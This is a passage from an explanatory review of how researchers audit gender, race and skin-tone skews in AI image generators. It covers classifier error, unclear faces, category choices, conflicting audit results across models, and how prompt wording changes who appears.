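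When a group is rare, specificity matters most, but auditors seldom know it precisely. If the 97% specificity came from a test on 100 pictures of men, its 95% interval runs from about 92% to 99%, and the corrected share of women could be anywhere from about 2% to 9.5%.

Correcting for labelling errors can raise or lower the measured share of men. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to measure a share of 76.4%. In a test on 1,832 generated faces, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that DeepFace labelled gender correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for FairFace. If half of the test faces were women and DeepFace was equally error-prone on Gupta and Brown's images, the corrected share would depend on which mistakes it made. The share would be about 81% if DeepFace mislabelled men and women at the same rate, and about 72%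 if all its errors were women labelled as men. The models would still produce mostly men in either case, but overall accuracy alone isn't enough to correct the figure.

Race labels can produce much larger distortions. Taking GPT-4o's labels as correct, *EquiSteer* reports that CLIP recognised only 26% of the white people in SDXL's images and 5% of those in images from SANA-1.5, an Nvidia model. It often labelled them Latino or Asian. CLIP probably misses them because web captions seldom mention that a white person is white. Human annotators labelled 68% of SDXL's unaltered pictures as white. If CLIP recognised 26% of those people, it would correctly label about 18% of all the pictures as white, close to the 20% that equal shares among five groups would give. The average gap between each group's share and 20% was 24.3 percentage points by GPT-4o's labels and 14.5 by CLIP's, so using CLIP hid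 about two-fifths of the skew. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, likewise found that measured shifts between training data and outputs can depend on the classifier.

### Why tests on photographs may not carry over

Wei and colleagues found that FairFace labelled gender correctly in 97% of a standard set of portrait photographs, and race in 90%. These rates may not hold for generated faces, which can differ from photographs in skin texture, lighting and realism. Wei and colleagues therefore also tested FairFace on faces from the eight generators they were auditing, using prompts that stated a gender, race and age group. FairFace labelled gender almost perfectly in these images and reliably told Asian from White faces.

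Such tests treat the prompt as the correct answer. If the generator doesn't follow the prompt, a correct label counts as an error. The generator may also produce an unusually typical face, which is easier to label than the faces it produces when the prompt doesn't mention race. CLIP's race labels matched the prompt for 95.3% of the 1,832 faces whose prompts stated race, but matched people's labels only about half the time on the neutral-prompt images and their altered versions in *EquiSteer*. The two tests also used different generators and categories. The first left out Latino, a label that CLIP often gave to white people, so the prompts probably explain only part of the difference. The safest check is to have people label a random sample of the audit's own images.

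A classifier's accuracy can also vary with the prompt. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compares the accuracy of three gender classifiers on faces generated from positive and negative descriptions, separately for each combination of gender and race. If a classifier mislabelled more women as men when the description was negative, auditors would wrongly conclude that the generator associates negative traits with men.

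### What happens to unclear faces

Many auditors discard pictures they can't label, which changes the sample. Suppose a generator draws 60 men and 40 women as firefighters, and masks hide the faces of 30 of the men and 10 of the women. The remaining pictures show 30 men and 30 women, so the skew disappears. An auditor who reports the 40 unclear pictures can at least say that the share of women is between 30%, if all the hidden figures are men, and 70%, if they are all women.

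The number of discarded pictures can be large. *EquiSteer* compared CLIP with GPT-4o and left out about a fifth of the images for race because GPT-4o was uncertain, but no more than about 4% for gender. Wei and colleagues replaced every picture in which their software found no face, including 20.7% of the pictures of "fearful" people generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5. Several models tended to draw frightened people with their hands over their faces, so those people were not counted.

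Small figures are also hard to label. Girrbach and colleagues shrank photographs with human labels and found that their multimodal model reached 90% accuracy on gender only when the shorter side was at least 30 pixels. Their classifier labelled the race of more than half of the people in the dataset as unclear. In tests it did so more often for White people than for others, so leaving out the unclear cases probably understates the White share.

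### When the labeller learned from similar data

Many labelling models were trained on web pictures and captions, as image generators are, and may have learned the same associations. Suppose a generator draws an engineer whose face is half hidden by goggles and a hard hat. If the labeller has learned that people in hard hats are usually men, it will label the engineer a man, and the audit will attribute the labeller's stereotype to the generator. The classifier that inferred gender from clothing shows that this can happen.

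To train the classifier that labelled race in LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues first searched for captions containing a country name or another keyword for each category, such as "India" for South Asian. Three multimodal models then labelled a million people per category. The researchers kept only those on whom all three models agreed with one another and with the keyword, which was 33.5% of the candidates for Black but 2.7% for Latino. The classifier therefore learned to recognise Latino people only from those whom the captions and all three models had already identified as Latino. It was 87% accurate on test images selected in the same way, which is weak evidence of its accuracy on people for whom the keyword and models would disagree.

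The researchers chose models with different training data to make shared errors less likely. That helps, but if the models all learned the same stereotype from the web, their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Labelling Stable Diffusion's output with CLIP is especially circular, because the generator uses CLIP to encode the prompt. Human annotators don't depend on the models, but they have stereotypes of their own. An auditor can reduce the influence of those stereotypes by showing annotators only the cropped face, without the clothes or workplace that reveal the job.

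### Do the labels impose the categories they measure?

A more basic objection is that sorting faces into two genders and a handful of races treats these categories as facts of nature. Girrbach and colleagues accept much of this. They describe race as a social construct with no basis in genetic variation, and they note that their list mixes skin colour (Black, White), geography (East Asian) and ethnicity (Hispanic). Such labels leave out people who don't fit them, and later researchers may treat the labels as fact.

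Auditors reply that they are measuring appearances and stereotypes, not identities. Contreras points out that generated people have no gender identity, so a label can't misgender them. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (2025), a study of how generators depict attractiveness, says it uses racial categories to examine bias, not to promote or "reify" them. Girrbach and colleagues add that race affects people's lives and that models demonstrably respond to it, so an audit without racial categories would miss racial biases. They use two genders because pictures rarely show that someone is non-binary. In one large dataset, human annotators chose the non-binary label less than 1% of the time.

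These replies justify using the categories to detect a skew between the groups the categories name, but they don't help the groups left out. An audit with two gender labels can't detect that a generator never draws androgynous-looking people. Wei and colleagues merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into "Others" because neither people nor software could separate them reliably. This made their labels more reliable, but the result wouldn't change if a generator drew Indian people in place of all Latino people.

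Skin-tone scales describe colour instead of assigning racial categories. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, based on how skin tans or burns in sunlight, and represents darker skin poorly. The newer Monk scale has ten reference shades from light to dark. Because the shades are in order, an auditor can measure how far a prompt shifts the skin tones in generated images, including within one racial group. But skin tone can't replace race, since viewers may assign people with the same skin tone to different races.

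Skin shades are also hard to judge. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) tested human and AI labellers on photographs of 19 people in varied lighting. Sixty volunteers, recruited at a Munich university, missed the reference shade by an average of 1.46 steps. When the researchers grouped the shades into three bands, the volunteers' average kappa with the reference labels was only 0.34. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did better, with an average error of 0.93 steps and a kappa of 0.71, so the researchers used it to label the generated portraits in their study of income and skin tone. They acknowledge that it may behave differently on generated faces than on photographs. One of the three image generators was also OpenAI's, so it and the labeller may have been trained on some of the same data.

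## What have audits of image generators found?

Four studies from 2023 set the pattern for later audits. Two of them tested how image generators depict people in different jobs. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images of several jobs with US labour statistics. White people make up 56% of US software developers but 99% of those in the model's images. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) tested DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion on about 150 occupations. The researchers grouped images from prompts that stated a gender and an ethnicity, then checked which groups the images of each job resembled most, rather than labelling each face. For "CEO" and "director", 97% of DALL·E 2's images matched white men.

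Naik and Nushi found that the share of women in DALL·E 2's images was close to the share in the US workforce for only eight of 43 jobs. For *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), Bloomberg made more than 5,000 images with Stable Diffusion. About 3% of the judges in the images looked like women, compared with 34% of US judges.

These studies covered models from 2022, and their results were all in the same direction. The audits of 2025 and 2026 covered a wider range of products, and their results conflict more.

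### How an average can hide the individual prompts

In March 2025 OpenAI released 4o image generation, which is built into its GPT-4o model. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety documentation for the release, describes it as far more capable than DALL·E 3. OpenAI tested both systems for bias using prompts that left gender and race open, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor" for individuals and "generate an image of three construction workers" for groups. It ran each prompt 20 times but did not publish the number of prompts or the error rate of its labels.

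| Prompts | Model | Men | White people | Gender entropy | Prompts that gave both genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | DALL·E 3 | 86% | 90% | 0.17 | 35% |
| Individuals | 4o image generation | 79% | 67% | 0.27 | 46% |
| Groups | DALL·E 3 | 61% | 81% | 0.82 | 95% |
| Groups | 4o image generation | 56% | 64% | 0.95 | 100% |

The newer system is more balanced by every measure in the table. But two different systems could both produce 79% men overall. One might draw about 79% men for every prompt, while the other draws only men for most prompts and only women for a few. A user who wants pictures of a doctor would get a mix of men and women from the first and probably a single gender from the second.

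The entropy figures suggest that 4o image generation is closer to the second. A split of 79 to 21 has a normalised entropy of

−(0.79 log 0.79 + 0.21 log 0.21)/log 2 ≈ 0.74

but OpenAI reports 0.27. Its definition covers only the scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI doesn't state whether it pooled all the images first or calculated the entropy of each prompt and averaged the results. Pooling would have given 0.74, so it almost certainly averaged over prompts, most of which lean heavily towards one gender.

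The last column of the table supports the same conclusion without any assumption about how OpenAI calculated entropy. If every prompt had a 79% chance of producing a man, fewer than 1% of prompts would give the same gender 20 times in a row, but 54% did in OpenAI's test. If there were 100 prompts, OpenAI's three figures would fit a set in which 46 gave only men, 8 gave only women, 37 gave about 86% men and 9 gave about 86% women, though other combinations would fit too. Without results for each prompt, nobody outside the company can tell which prompts produced the women.

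Prompts for groups give different results. The pooled entropy for 4o image generation would be 0.99, close to the reported 0.95, so nearly every group prompt produces a mixture of men and women. An auditor who tested only group prompts would have found the system almost balanced.

Race also varies more within prompts than gender does. For individuals drawn by 4o image generation, OpenAI reports an entropy of 0.36 over seven racial categories, compared with the 0.53 it would be if images from all prompts were pooled. It found more than one race in 85% of prompts, up from 52% with DALL·E 3. However, a prompt counts as mixed if just one of its 20 images gets a different label, so a classifier that mislabels 5% of white faces would make nearly two-thirds of all-white prompts look mixed.

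In images of individuals, the white share fell from 90% to 67% and the Black share rose from 0% to 19%, but the East Asian share fell from 7% to 2%. In images of groups, the East Asian share also fell, from 13% to 4%. OpenAI's summary says the new system shows less bias on all its metrics. That is accurate for the metrics it chose, but none of them measures whether a particular group became rarer.

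OpenAI also tested prompts that it thought called for people with specific attributes, such as "The founding fathers". The people in the images had the expected attributes 97% of the time with 4o image generation and 92% with DALL·E 3. 4o image generation therefore produced more variety on neutral prompts without making more errors on these specific ones.

### Which jobs come out as male?

Contreras audited 13 commercial models and found that men appeared in 61.0% of the 965 images. He also compared how often men appeared across three groups of jobs.

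| Group of jobs | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | 81.1% | 93.0% | +11.9 points |
| Balanced | 49.8% | 68.3% | +18.5 points |
| Female-dominated | 17.0% | 22.5% | +5.5 points |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes by exaggerating the gender imbalances in the workforce. This holds for male-dominated jobs. For female-dominated jobs, he writes that the share of men was 5.6 points lower in the images than in the workforce, but his own averages show a higher share in the images. The minus sign in his results probably means that the images were less stereotyped than the workforce, not that they showed fewer men. The difference for those jobs is also small enough to be due to chance. The figures fit a general tilt towards men better than an exaggeration of stereotypes in both directions, and the tilt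 was largest for jobs that men and women hold in about equal numbers.

The models clearly separated jobs that mostly men do from jobs that mostly women do, but they reflected smaller differences between occupations only loosely. Across all the jobs, the share of men in the images had a correlation of 0.87 with the share of men in those jobs in the US workforce. Within each of the three groups, the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.55.

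The models differed mostly on the balanced jobs. For male-dominated jobs, 11 of the 13 drew at least 88% men. For balanced jobs, the share of men ranged from 40% for Runway's Gen-4 to 96% for Recraft V3, with OpenAI's GPT Image 1 at 88% and Google's Imagen 4 at 44%. Each of these figures comes from 25 images, so the margin of error is up to about 20 points and the exact ranking is unreliable. The 13 models also aren't fully independent, since they come from eight companies. Two versions of Flux had identical scores in all three groups, as did two versions of Imagen 4.

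Contreras identifies Amazon's Nova Canvas as the most balanced model. Men appeared in 64% of its images of male-dominated jobs and 37.5% of its images of female-dominated ones. He reports that this 26.5-point gap is not significant, but with about 25 images in each group, his test could easily miss a real difference. Nova Canvas also scores well because the target is equal shares of men and women. Its images of male-dominated jobs showed a smaller share of men than the US workforce has in those jobs.

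The open models in Gupta and Brown, four versions of Stable Diffusion, drew men in 57.6% of images for ten jobs that women mostly do (about 54% without cleaners, a doubtful case). None of the 13 models in Contreras exceeded 37.5% for its group of female-dominated jobs. The three older versions of Stable Diffusion drew 76 to 83% of teachers and 71 to 80% of social workers as men, although women hold 74% and 82% of those jobs in the United States.

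The choice of jobs probably doesn't explain this difference, because men make up a similar share of the workforce in the two lists, about 19% and 17%. The models and labels also differ. DeepFace tends to make more gender errors than some alternatives, and Gupta and Brown checked it on only 50 images, with one of them agreeing with it on 48. But an error rate of a few percent could not turn 22.5% into 57.6%, so most of the difference must come from the models or the wording of the prompts.

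The two audits found similar shares of men in images of male-dominated jobs, 93% in Contreras and about 95% in Gupta and Brown. Every version of Stable Diffusion drew at least 94% of construction workers, firefighters, engineers and programmers as men. In small samples of images from GPT Image 1, all the construction workers were also men, but 20% of the programmers were women.

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested five models on 151 occupations in English and German, generating four images per prompt and 21,140 in total. The FairFace classifier labelled the people in the images. Averaged over the five models, the English prompts produced 86% men for construction and maintenance, 74% for technical jobs and engineering, 63% for business and management, and 28% for healthcare and social services. Overall, three of the models produced more men than women, DALL·E 3 produced about equal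 numbers, and Flux.1-dev produced more women than men.

The result for Flux conflicts with that of Contreras, who found 69.3% men in images from Flux1.1 pro, a related commercial version. Some of the difference may come from the type of picture requested. Klassert and colleagues asked for "a photo of the face of" a person with a given job or for the faces of a group, while Contreras asked for people at work in a described setting. OpenAI's figures suggest that including groups could by itself bring a model's average closer to equal shares.

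Klassert and colleagues also compared their images with German labour statistics and found no amplification. Every model except Playground v2.5 drew a smaller share of men in technical jobs than the statistics show. The researchers could only roughly match their 151 job titles to broad sectors, which weakens this evidence. Some of their German prompts also used feminine titles such as "Buchhalterin" (female accountant), which would have lowered the share of men if those images were included in the comparison.

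### Who appears when the prompt names no job?

Job prompts combine how a model depicts people in general with how it depicts a profession. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* uses prompts that don't mention a profession. It tests Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, also called Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on January 28, 2026. Each model generated 400 images for each of the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", always with the word "photorealistic" added. DeepFace labelled the 3,200 faces, and the study compared each group's share with an equal split.

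| Result | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Men | 6.3% | 70.6% |
| White people | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Average apparent age | 26.5 years | 31.7 years |

By default, GPT Image 1.5 draws mostly men and Gemini draws mostly women, so pooling their results gives a mild skew (61.5% women) that neither model shows. GPT Image 1.5's average also depends heavily on the choice of phrases, since it drew 99.2% men for "a human being" but mostly women for "someone". Gemini drew at least 86.5% women for each of the four phrases.

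In Contreras's audit, Google's model also produced images of men less often than OpenAI's did, with men appearing in 52% of Imagen 4's images and 66.7% of GPT Image 1's. The two audits used different models and prompts, so the difference between the companies doesn't seem to depend on a single test.

The two models look almost the same in DeepFace's race labels, which classified none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black or Asian and only 2.4% of GPT Image 1.5's as Black. Measurements of skin colour showed a clearer difference. For "a person", Gemini's faces averaged 5.1 on the ten-step Monk scale, where higher numbers are darker, compared with 3.5 for GPT Image 1.5. The paper suggests that make-up on women's faces may account for part of this. It reports no human check of the race labels, so the figure of 96% white is less certain than the sample of 3,200 images might make it seem. An error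 rate of several percent could hide most of the people in other groups, but it could not make a varied population look almost entirely white unless the classifier consistently labelled one group as white.

For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) collected 51,300 faces from 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026. Most of the prompts named a race or nationality, a sex and one of eight jobs. Prompts in what the researchers call default conditions left out one of the three. Judging from the totals, each system produced 560 images from prompts that didn't state a sex and 80 from prompts that didn't state a race or nationality.

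These images could show which gender or race each of 27 systems generates when the prompt doesn't specify it. But the paper studies attractiveness and doesn't report the shares of men and women or of racial groups for the default conditions, so it can't show whether the opposite defaults of Gemini and GPT Image are typical. It does show that a skew can remain when the prompt specifies who appears. On the two main automated measures, every system's faces requested as white scored higher for attractiveness than its faces requested as Black or Nigerian. The gap between white and Black faces was about two to three times as large as in photographs of real people. An audit that only counts people by race would miss this gap, since everyone in the images has the requested race.

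### How far do the audits agree on race?

White people were the largest group in nearly every set of images. They made up 59.1% of the people drawn, on average, by the four versions of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested. In the images Klassert and colleagues generated from English prompts, the white share was 68% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 70% for Midjourney v6.1, 87% for Flux.1-dev and 91% for Playground v2.5. Gupta and Brown measured 62% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which is reasonably close to 68% given that the two audits used different jobs, wordings and classifiers.

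Audits of DALL·E 3 disagree on both race and gender. In OpenAI's test, 90% of the people the model drew were white and almost none were Black or Indian. When Klassert and colleagues used English prompts, 43% were white, 16% Black, 17% Asian and 23% Indian. Men made up 86% of the people in OpenAI's test and about half in Klassert's. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), which compared five models on a few occupations, found that DALL·E 3 drew mostly Asian people, and more women than men in several roles.

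Neither sampling error nor the choice of racial categories can explain such a large difference. Klassert's four categories leave out Latino and Middle Eastern people, but these people made up only 3% of the individuals in OpenAI's count. Including images of groups might explain some of the difference in gender, but it explains little of the difference in race, because OpenAI found that 81% of the people in DALL·E 3's group images were white too.

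Prompt rewriting is a more likely cause. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, GPT-4 writes the prompts that ChatGPT sends to DALL·E 3. Klassert and colleagues note that DALL·E 3 automatically revises prompts, and they suspect this explains why it handled German better than the other models. If the rewriting added ethnicities in one audit and not in the other, the same image model could produce both results. Neither audit includes a count of how often the rewritten prompts named a gender or race, so this remains a guess. An auditor who knows only that an image came from "DALL·E 3" can't safely use any of the three results to describe the underlying model.

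Visitors to Klassert's website compared images from pairs of models and, across 459 comparisons, rated DALL·E 3 best on bias. Their votes make it unlikely that the variety the classifier found in those images was just a classification error, but they aren't evidence about the images that OpenAI tested.

### Are newer systems less skewed?

The cleanest evidence comes from Gupta and Brown, who tested four successive versions of Stable Diffusion with the same prompts and settings.

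| Version | Men | Average distance from 50% | Women's shortfall against the US workforce | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points | 56.7% |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points | 57.1% |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points | 60.7% |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points | 62.0% |

The share of men rose with SDXL and then fell to its lowest level with version 3 Medium. Nearly all of that fall came from the jobs that women mostly do, where men dropped from 65.5% of the images to 45.2%. For both teachers and social workers, the share fell to 45%. The other ten jobs hardly changed on average, though the share of men among pilots rose from 80–88% in the earlier versions to 98%.

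Version 3 Medium is clearly better than version 1.5 when judged against the workforce, but no better when judged against equal shares, because the average distance from 50% is almost the same. A job whose images go from 70% men to 30% lowers the overall share of men but stays exactly as far from an even split. The racial figures got slightly worse, although DeepFace's race labels are too uncertain to give much weight to a rise of about five points.

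The peak at SDXL may partly reflect the small image size Gupta and Brown used. Even so, they warn about a "deployment gap", in which people keep using a popular version that is more skewed than the one before or after it. The warning is reasonable because releasing a new model does not change the images an old one makes.

For OpenAI's models, several audits cover successive versions, but with different methods.

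| Model | Audit | Prompts | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | OpenAI | Individuals | 86% | 90% |
| DALL·E 3 | Klassert and colleagues | 151 jobs in English | About half | 43% |
| 4o image generation | OpenAI | Individuals | 79% | 67% |
| GPT Image 1 | Contreras | 75 jobs | 66.7% | Not measured |
| GPT Image 1 | Gupta and Brown | Five jobs | 70% | Not reported |
| GPT Image 1.5 | *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* | Four words for a person | 70.6% | 96.9% |

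Developers use 4o image generation under the name GPT Image 1. Depending on which figure is picked for each model in this table, the white share could appear to fall from 90% to 67% or rise from 43% to 96.9%. Only OpenAI's comparison tested two of the models on the same prompts, and it found a modest improvement in gender and a larger one in race.

Gupta and Brown compared GPT Image 1 with Stable Diffusion on the same five jobs, using only one wording and 20 images per job for GPT Image 1. In their text they report 68.5% men for GPT Image 1, which is impossible with 100 images, and the figures in their table average 70%. The four versions of Stable Diffusion averaged 84.5%. But the researchers had picked the five jobs on which Stable Diffusion was most stereotyped, after seeing its results. Some of its extreme scores were probably due to chance, so a model tested afterwards on the same jobs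 would tend to look better even if it were equally skewed. Gupta and Brown rightly call the comparison preliminary.

Automated measurements can also produce a misleading trend across model versions. Alvero and colleagues found that faces from newer versions of Midjourney and GPT Image scored closer to real photographs on automated measures of attractiveness. But when 550 American adults rated a sample of the faces, the gap between generated faces and photographs barely narrowed for OpenAI's models and widened for Midjourney's. The researchers suggest that software trained on real photographs may miss what makes newer synthetic faces appealing. Gender labels are much more reliable than beauty scores, but an auditor comparing models released several years apart should still check the labels on images from each model.

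OpenAI hasn't published figures extending its 2025 comparison to its latest models. In 2025 it called the share of mixed prompts and the entropy its "key metrics for measuring progress". OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, contains neither metric and no other measure of who appears in the images. The September card for Images 2.5 doesn't include them either. Both cards focus on harmful content, such as sexual images and deepfakes. OpenAI's safety documents therefore don't show whether the models have improved since 2025.

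### Do the audits show that the training data is to blame?

None of these audits compared its images with the models' training data, yet several of the researchers name that data as a cause. Contreras opens by describing gender skews in LAION-5B and later calls his results consistent with evidence that models learn such associations. He cites the same reference for both points, but it has a row of Xs in place of its identifying number, so readers can't easily look it up. Even a sound reference would not show that Recraft V3 or GPT Image 1 was trained on LAION-5B.

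Contreras lists better training data and changes to training as possible reasons why Nova Canvas is more balanced, but he thinks the most likely one is that Amazon rewrites prompts or filters the finished images. If he is right, auditors can't tell from the product's output how skewed its model is. The same problem applies to the other 12 products, whose skews he attributes to their training data without checking for such steps.

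*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* suggests that Gemini's surplus of women might come from deliberate efforts to counteract a male bias in the training data, and that GPT Image 1.5's surplus of men might reflect uncurated pictures from the internet. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tests neither. If the results had been reversed, the same explanations would have fit equally well with the two models swapped.

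Gupta and Brown write that AI systems trained on internet data absorb the segregation of the labour market. They could have tested this more easily than the other auditors, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on the open LAION collection, but they compared its images only with the workforce. The three older versions drew most teachers as men, although most American teachers are women, so copying the US workforce can't explain the result. The training images might show mostly male teachers, the models might have exaggerated a smaller imbalance, or DeepFace might have mislabelled some of the women.

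OpenAI doesn't name a cause for the skew in its 2025 system card. It proposes adding more diverse examples to post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training. If that reduced the skew, it would show that post-training can change the result, but the skew could still have originated elsewhere.

Alvero and colleagues are more careful, noting that successive releases differ in training data, filtering, tuning to users' preferences and architecture all at once, so comparing them can't show which change mattered. The same limitation applies to the fall in men depicted between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

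Gemini and GPT Image 1.5 have opposite defaults, with 94% women in one product and 71% men in the other. If both companies trained mainly on similar pictures from the public web, those pictures alone can't explain the difference. At least one company must have selected its data differently, tuned its model differently or altered the prompts.

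## How much does the wording of the prompt change the result?

Stable Diffusion produces mostly men for "a portrait photo of an attorney" but mostly women for "a photo of an attorney at work". Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found this reversal in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, when they tested 62 occupations in four neutral wordings, with 500 images for each combination. An auditor who had used only one of the two prompts would have reported a clear skew among attorneys, toward men or toward women depending on the prompt.

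The other two wordings asked for "a photo of the face of" an attorney and for an attorney "smiling". Averaged over the occupations, images from the portrait wording were about five to seven points further from an even split than images from any of the other three. That average leaves out any occupation whose images leaned the opposite way from its training images, so it almost certainly excludes attorneys under at least one wording. The effect of wording is therefore larger than five to seven points for some jobs.

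### How ordinary words change who appears

Words such as "portrait" and "at work" accompany different kinds of pictures on the web. A law firm may publish formal portraits of its partners, while a stock-photo agency may caption a staged office scene "attorney at work". If fewer women appear in the formal portraits than in the staged scenes, a model that has learned from both will draw fewer women when the prompt includes "portrait". This is a plausible explanation of the attorney result, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other possible causes.

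A job title in a prompt can have several meanings. In the training captions that Seshadri and colleagues examined, "president" referred to the heads of a business association, a cricket board and a basketball team's operations, among others. Stable Diffusion mostly drew national leaders, often American ones, when given the prompt "a photo of the face of a president". An auditor who compared those images with the share of women among company presidents would be comparing two different jobs. The captions for "teacher" included a percussion teacher and an art teacher, but the generated images showed teachers in classrooms.

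Connecting words seem to matter less. In a few exploratory tests, *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 3 drew the same content for "picture that shows a nurse" and the garbled "picture that shows a person that shows a nurse". Swapping near-synonyms is riskier, since GPT Image 1.5 gave opposite results for "an individual" and "someone".

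### Separating the wording from a stable tendency

An auditor can measure the effect of wording by putting every job into every prompt template, which statisticians call a crossed design. Suppose a generator gives the following shares of men, with 100 images for each combination of job and template.

| Job | "Portrait of" | "Photo of" | "At work" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 98% | 95% | 92% | 95% |
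| Attorney | 76% | 50% | 24% | 50% |
| Nurse | 6% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Average | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The auditor takes each cell's distance from the overall average of 50, squares it and adds up the nine squares, which gives 13,522. Doing the same with the job averages, each counted three times because there are three templates, gives 12,150, and the template averages give 600. The remaining 772 is the interaction, which arises because the same change of wording moves some jobs more than others. Differences between jobs therefore account for 90% of the variation, differences between templates for 4% and the interaction for 6%. Sampling error would add only about 40 to the interaction, so chance can't explain it.

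This generator tends to draw mechanics as men and nurses as women however the prompt is worded, but the share of attorneys it draws as men ranges from 24% to 76% depending on the wording. The 4% for templates makes wording look unimportant because the shares of men among mechanics and nurses are already so close to 100% and 0% that they can't change much. An auditor who tests mainly jobs with strong stereotypes will tend to conclude that wording hardly matters, so an audit should report the range for each job as well as the overall split.

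In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues tested every combination of five hospital jobs, six models with downloadable weights and five prompt wordings. They asked for "a portrait of" each person, either with no adjective or with "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" before "portrait". They made 100 images per combination, 15,000 in total, and labelled them by hand. The table shows the share of men for two of the models, with the range across the five wordings.

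| Job | FLUX.1-dev, average | FLUX.1-dev, range | Qwen-Image, average | Qwen-Image, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 73% | 43–96% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Hospital director | 17% | 2–41% | 100% | 100% |
| Nurse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Paramedic | 9% | 0–37% | 93% | 67–100% |
| Surgeon | 23% | 5–67% | 100% | 100% |

These averages and ranges imply that wording, including its interaction with the job, accounts for 26% to 35% of the variation in FLUX.1-dev's shares and about 2% of the variation in Qwen-Image's. A test with one prompt per job would therefore have been fairly accurate for Qwen-Image but inaccurate for FLUX.1-dev. FLUX.1-dev drew 67% of surgeons as men when prompted for a "corporate" portrait and 5% when prompted for a "beautiful" one. Neither word states a gender, but people use "beautiful" more often to describe women, so plainer templates would probably produce a smaller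 range.

All six models drew every nurse as a woman with all five wordings, 3,000 nurses in total. This is strong evidence of a stable tendency, at least for portraits.

Kolli and colleagues varied the setting and phrasing of each job prompt and found further evidence that strong skews persist when prompts are reworded. Each of their four models drew at least 98% of dancers as women and at least 94% of mechanics as men, and these shares moved by no more than eight points between settings. But the researchers selected these jobs to illustrate persistence, so the results don't show how rewording affects a job like attorney.

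The same paper reports that 93.3% of the links between a job and a visual label did not change significantly with the wording. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the labels include clothing, tools and camera angles as well as gender, and each appears on average in only about 1% of images. That is about two of the 180 images per job and model, too few for the test to detect most changes.

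### Naming a job or describing it

An auditor can also describe a job instead of naming it. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* compares two Midjourney images for each of 67 occupations, one from a prompt that named the job and one from a prompt that described it. Men appeared in 82.1% of the images from prompts that named the job and 65.7% of those from descriptions. The gender changed for 15 jobs, including 13 that changed from a man to a woman, such as architect, astronaut and firefighter.

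With one image per prompt, any single change could be luck, but a split of 13 to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause is less clear, because a description can change the meaning of the prompt as well as its wording. For example, a doctor was described as "someone who helps people in hospital", which fits a nurse equally well. If the model drew more women because it was drawing other jobs, the result doesn't show that it stereotypes the original job less.

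The largest test of such rewording is MAGBIG, a benchmark that Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, built in nine languages. It has 3,630 prompts covering 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, such as "ambitious". The researchers generated 100 images per prompt with each of five models, more than 1.8 million in total, and used FairFace to label gender. They compared four kinds of occupational prompt:

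- The direct prompt names the job. In Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish it uses the generic masculine, a grammatically masculine title that by convention covers everyone, such as the German "Doktor".
- The indirect prompt describes the job, for example "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" for an accountant.
- The feminine prompt uses a title that refers only to women, such as "Doktorin".
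- The gender-star prompt, used only in German, joins both forms with an asterisk, as in "Doktor*in".

Direct prompts produced strong skews in every language and model. Indirect prompts reduced the average distance from an even split but didn't eliminate it, and how much they reduced it varied by model and language. Feminine titles produced almost only women, so the models can draw women in these jobs when the prompt specifies women.

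The skew was no worse in languages that use the generic masculine, as it should have been if the generic masculine were the main cause. English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese prompts also produced strong skews, and one model, MultiFusion, was much more skewed in Spanish than in French, although both languages use the generic masculine. Rinner (2025), in a statement from the Technical University of Munich, quotes one of the researchers as saying that language structures have "a considerable influence" on bias. The results support this only in the broad sense that changing the language changes the images.

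The gender star lowered the skew slightly more than the indirect descriptions did, but while it could turn a man into a woman, it didn't usually do the reverse. Friedrich and colleagues trace this to the way the text encoder splits words. It splits the feminine "Juristin" (lawyer) into the masculine stem and the feminine ending, and the inclusive "Jurist*in" into the same two parts with the star between them. The star has little effect, so the model treats the inclusive form much like the feminine one. The star could therefore make the skew worse for jobs that a model already draws as female.

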